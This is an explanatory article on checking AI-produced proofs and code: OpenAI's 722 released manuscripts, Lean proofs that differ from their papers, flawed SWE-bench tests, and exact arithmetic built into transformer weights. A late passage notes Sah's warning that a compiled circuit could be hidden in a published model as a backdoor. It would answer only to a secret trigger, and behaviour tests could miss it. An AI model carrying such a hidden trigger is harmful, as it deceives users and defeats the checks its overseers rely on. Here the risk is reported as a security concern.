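The competition results are weaker evidence that a model can do without outside checks. Automatic checks may have supplied rewards during training, even if none were used during the competition. People graded the finished proofs, and without those grades a reader would have had only the model's claim that they were correct. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and its developers described this to Scientific American as progress against hallucination. A model that reliably declined to answer when it had no proof would need less outside checking, but one such case cannot establish how reliable the model is.

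Harder problems are also harder to grade. When an OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Olympiad graders have a reference solution and relatively little to read, but only a handful of people may be qualified to judge a research paper.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

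On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. The manuscripts were mostly produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

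About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

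Experts had not read all 722 manuscripts, so the fact that only 17 were changed doesn't establish a low error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who later helped to check the Riemann proof, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Some manuscripts are also hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior colleague who would have thrown one paper "straight into the bin" as a journal editor.

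Independent confirmation has been slow where no formal proof exists. One of the most prominent results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that nobody had yet verified the proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work the result simplifies, did not know whether anyone understood it. Outsiders certified the Riemann proof in a day, even though it was far longer and just as obscure, because it was written in Lean.

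Formalising every result is a possible remedy, but it can take a lot of work. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points, which grew to 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep earlier theorem that nobody had formalised. The effort varies a lot. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and only another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution.

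### When the formal proof is a different proof

A Lean proof may also fail to vindicate the paper that it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a problem from school algebra. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. This is true, because

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1)

They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked it to write the argument in Lean. This factorization is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it. This proved the theorem, but the argument the model had been asked to translate was still wrong.

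Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper requires control of four additional derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different form and proof in the Lean code. They say the code does not confirm all of the paper's arguments, but they do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

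This hardly matters to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it does to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper, since that step may have no formal proof. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical language in every case. This worst-case result does not show that faithful translation is impossible for an ordinary paper.

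### Tests that reject correct answers

Most software has no proof of correctness, so developers rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of how well models program, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code, and its solution counts as correct if the project's tests pass.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, which models had often failed to solve, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4%. These tests rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a detail that the problem description never mentions. OpenAI chose problems where flaws were likely, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, have flawed tests, and even a perfect programmer could fail them.

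When a test rejects a correct solution, the search continues, which gives wrong programs more chances to pass. Such tests also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and a model that remembers the original solution can meet a requirement that nobody could infer from the description.

### Questions without a checker

A checker needs a definition of success that a program can apply. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that essay writing has none, which makes it hard to establish whether a model's criticism of its own essay helped. There is also no such definition for an illuminating proof or a wedding plan that suits the couple, though a program can check that the plan stays within budget.

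Questions about the world pose a different difficulty because a program can't derive the truth of a historical claim or a diagnosis from axioms. A database can help, but someone has to verify its contents. No one can conclusively check a forecast until the outcome is known.

Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof is correct without showing whether it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing papers that contained the solutions, The Decoder reported. Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as open, used "open" to mean only that he did not know of a solution.

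## Can exact computation be built into the network itself?

A language model can use a separate program, such as a calculator or proof checker, only by writing text. But a network's own parameters can hold an exact method, as Bai and colleagues showed with a transformer for multiplication. Some researchers have trained a model to operate a calculator placed between its layers. Others have written programs directly as parameters, and one of them has added such a program to existing language models.

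### A calculator between the layers

Andrew Trask and colleagues made an early attempt in 2018 with Neural Arithmetic Logic Units. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by arbitrary weights, but these units pushed their weights towards −1, 0 or 1, so that their outputs would be sums and differences of their inputs. To multiply, they added logarithms, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab). However, the units worked on numerical values, which a language model first has to extract from tokens.

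In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues (2024) used a language model's internal state to control a component that does exact arithmetic in a single step. They report that their system did better on average than GPT-4o, with or without a code interpreter, on a range of mathematical tests.

In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) built a similar component, the Integrated Gated Calculator, into Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted the 17-million-parameter module after an early layer and left the model's own parameters unchanged.

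1. When the user's message ends, the module finds the tokens that describe the calculation and works out the operator and each digit.
2. A fixed calculator, which training cannot change, computes the result on the same chip as the network.
3. The module uses the result to change the internal states of the tokens that follow. Learned gates control the size of each change and can stay near zero when the message contains no arithmetic.

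The first step needs special training. Gradient descent relies on small changes affecting the result, but the calculator rounds its input to whole digits, so a small change usually has no effect. Dietz and Klakow therefore labelled every training example with the correct numbers and operator, and trained the module to match them.

They tested the model on BIG-bench Arithmetic, which has numbers of up to five digits. The comparison model had the same number of added parameters and the same training data, but no calculator.

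| Operation | Without the calculator | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% |
| Division | 75% | 98% |

A version of the module with both the calculator and a learned path around it did worse than the one with only the calculator. Dietz and Klakow suspect that the learned path developed faster, generalised badly and interfered with the exact results.

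The module can only handle numbers up to a maximum length, which its designers must set before training. Each training example contained one calculation in a simple, recognisable format. Dietz and Klakow did not test word problems, where much of the difficulty is working out which calculation to do.

### Programs written as weights

A programmer can also set every parameter by hand or with a compiler. RASP (2021) is a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and the compiler Tracr (2023) translates RASP programs into a transformer's parameters. Researchers mainly use the resulting small networks to test methods of interpreting neural networks.

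Exact programs need exact yes-or-no decisions, which a network can make with ordinary neurons. The function ReLU, common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. For any whole number t,

ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) = 1 if t ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, uses three such tests to find each binary digit of a − b. Let P be the digit's place value, and let D be the difference between a and b when one counts only that digit and those to its right. The digit is then one less than the number of true statements among these three:

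D ≥ −P

D ≤ −1

D ≥ P

In binary, 5 − 3 is 101 − 011. For the middle digit, P is 2 and D is 1 − 3 = −2. The first two statements are true, so the digit is 1, which matches the middle digit of the correct answer, 010 (2 in binary). The network can compute all the digits at once, without borrowing from one column to the next. Turkcan confirmed that the method works for all 65,536 pairs of eight-digit binary numbers.

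Loom builds a computer around this subtraction. An earlier design, in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), used ten layers for one instruction, which subtracts and then jumps to another part of the program if the result is not positive. Any program can be written with that instruction alone, but the programs are long. Loom supports 22 instructions with eight layers. In each forward pass, it fetches an instruction, reads the numbers, subtracts, stores the result and selects the next instruction. The last layer rounds stored values back to exactly −1 or 1, so small errors cannot build up. A loop repeats the forward pass until the program ends. Turkcan's compiler translates C programs, including the game Snake and a Sudoku solver with 284 instructions.

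*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer, built by the company Percepta, that contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run. Loom overwrites a fixed-size memory, while Percepta's transformer writes each step as new tokens and uses attention to look up earlier values. Ordinary attention compares the current token with every earlier one, which becomes very slow after a million steps.

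austegard.com's *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* explains that Percepta avoids this by representing memory addresses as points on a parabola. If the network stores address k as the point (k, k²), it can score that point for a request for address q as

2qk − k² = q² − (k − q)²

The score is highest when k = q. Because the points lie in a plane, a geometric method can find the highest-scoring one without checking them all, in time that grows logarithmically with the number of steps. According to daily.dev, the system produced over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor in demonstrations that included a very hard Sudoku.

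Percepta's interpreter and Loom both show that a transformer can execute programs exactly. But neither is a general language model, so neither can parse a word problem.

### A circuit inside a language model

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) added compiled arithmetic to two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. In both models, each token's internal state is a list of 2,560 numbers.

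1. The compiler lengthens this list by 1,140 numbers in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The circuit stores its values there, beside the model's own.
2. When the text contains a problem such as "417 × 86 =", the first layers of the circuit recognise the format and collect the digits.
3. The middle layers calculate the result.
4. The last layers raise the scores of the right tokens, so that the model writes the result.
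5. After the last digit, the circuit adds nothing more to the scores, and the original network continues the text.

The main obstacle is that these models rescale the internal state in every layer, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold. A stored 7 might become 0.7 or 70. Sah therefore stores a reference value of 1 beside the circuit's other numbers. If the unknown factor is λ, the 7 becomes 7λ and the 1 becomes λ, and dividing the first by the second gives 7. The network has no operation for division, but a group of neurons with exponentially spaced settings can approximate it closely enough to recover the digit.

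Sah tested the models on 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits.

| Measure | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, counting only digits from the circuit | 99.17% | 100% |
| Correct whole number in the model's output | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| The same, counting added decimals as errors | 90.75% | 99.50% |
| Fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead of a circuit | 42.2% | 61.7% |

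The third row shows that the model can still spoil an exact result. Granite sometimes added a decimal point and more digits after the circuit had finished.

The fine-tuned models are a weak comparison. Sah trained them for only 400 steps, and the training apparently made Qwen worse, since the unmodified model scored 73.7% in the same comparison. Dietz and Klakow's fine-tuned model reached 95% on addition without a calculator, though on a different test.

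The circuit covers only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and it multiplies only if the two numbers have at most seven digits in total. It therefore cannot multiply two four-digit numbers, the task that ordinary training failed to teach in Bai and colleagues' experiments. It also does not handle decimals, parentheses or sums of more than two numbers. In 10,534 tests with text outside its range, it never activated by mistake. Sah also built a circuit for division, which was right in all 10,000 tests at high numerical precision but only 56.1% of the time at the precision these models normally use.

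The simplest way to store the enlarged models roughly doubled the memory they needed. A more efficient version, which stored only the circuit's nonzero weights, used 16% more memory than the original model for Granite and 34% more for Qwen. This version took 36% longer to process a text of 2,048 tokens for Granite and 49% longer for Qwen.

Exact arithmetic in this narrow format hardly changed the two models' scores on language and reasoning tests. On the word problems in GSM8K, both models improved by less than one percentage point.

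An early version made Granite worse at such problems. It wrote results one digit at a time, although Granite normally reads and writes digits in groups of up to three. Accuracy on 60 GSM8K problems fell from 68% to 37%. The circuit calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, but the model misread the unfamiliar tokens. Writing the digits in Granite's usual groups solved this.

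These results show that a transformer can combine exact arithmetic with language ability, but Sah had to widen the network to achieve this. When he instead cleared space within Granite's original 2,560 numbers, the model still got 97.5% of the arithmetic right, but its loss on ordinary text rose from about 2.7 to 7.5 nats per token. The work is a preprint from November 2026 by one independent researcher, who tested the circuits with his own programs, so the percentages need independent confirmation.

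### Testing every possible step

Training can also produce exact arithmetic if each step has few enough possible inputs to test them all. Mohsenvand (2026) did this in *Sketchpad* with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that can read images. An ordinary program shows the model three cells of a written calculation, usually one column. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program records these and moves on.

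For addition, each of the two digits can be 0 to 9 or blank, and there may or may not be a carry. This gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible views. The other operations bring the total to 2,446. The original model got only 12 right, but after training it got all of them right.

Mohsenvand proved in Lean that if a model gives the correct output for every view, and the outside program follows the procedure correctly, then calculations of any length will also be correct. The proof works because the model receives only the current view, not its earlier steps. In a chain of thought, each step can depend on everything written so far, and Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests can then rule out a later error.

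Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in a test of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216, with up to 32,768 tokens for each answer. Both got every product right and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Leading models can therefore already do long multiplication if they are allowed enough tokens. Sketchpad's main advantage is that its users can know in advance that the steps will be right.

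The training reduced accuracy on GSM8K. A version that controls when it uses the sheet solved 49.1% of problems not used in its development, compared with 54.9% for the original model.

### What is gained over calling a calculator?

Sah also connected the models to an ordinary Python program, which got every test problem right and added no parameters to the network. A built-in circuit is therefore worth adding only if it has other advantages.

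Building exact computation into the network can save time, because the model does not have to write a call and wait for the result. Dietz and Klakow also suggest, but have not tested, installing the calculator before a model learns to predict text. The model could then use exact results throughout its training, instead of first learning to guess them. Sah gives another reason, which is that some systems forbid running outside code for security.

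But built-in circuits create a security risk, because someone could hide a harmful circuit in a published model and make it respond only to a secret trigger. Sah warns that ordinary tests of the model's behaviour could not reliably detect the circuit, though inspecting the weights might.

A calculator can also handle longer numbers without changes to the network. Neither design prevents a model from choosing the wrong calculation, which Sketchpad's conversational version did in about 7% of word problems.

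### Checkers and searches

Any computation that a programmer can specify exactly might be built into a network in the same way. Sah compiled a circuit that evaluates short logical formulas, and it was right in all 1,728 tests. The Sudoku solvers in Loom and Percepta's transformer carry out a search. Lean's kernel is a program too, so a looped transformer with enough memory could in principle run it, although none of these projects tried.

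In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the weights of small transformers without any training. On 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 got every one of 2,000 new examples right. One network found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the difference between the two.

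The agents did much worse with language. Their best network for judging whether a text was positive or negative relied on 1,515 handwritten word patterns. Their networks for deciding whether two sentences meant the same thing did worse than always giving the more common answer.

Developers can also compile a network that has learned its task from examples. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small story generator and built it into Qwen3.5-0.8B. In runs of 300 characters, the built-in copy's output matched the original generator's exactly. The copy also had the same weaknesses, including losing track of who was in the story within a few sentences. The combined model took up 18.1 gigabytes, about ten times as much as Qwen alone. Chawla and Dhiman do not claim any advantage over running the two models separately.

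Compiling a learned proof grader exactly would likewise preserve its mistakes. Exact computation also has limits in open-ended search, because nobody can list the ideas that might lead to a new proof the way a Sudoku solver lists the possible digits for each square. A compiled program could keep an exact record of what a model has tried, but the choice of what to try next would still depend on what the model had learned.
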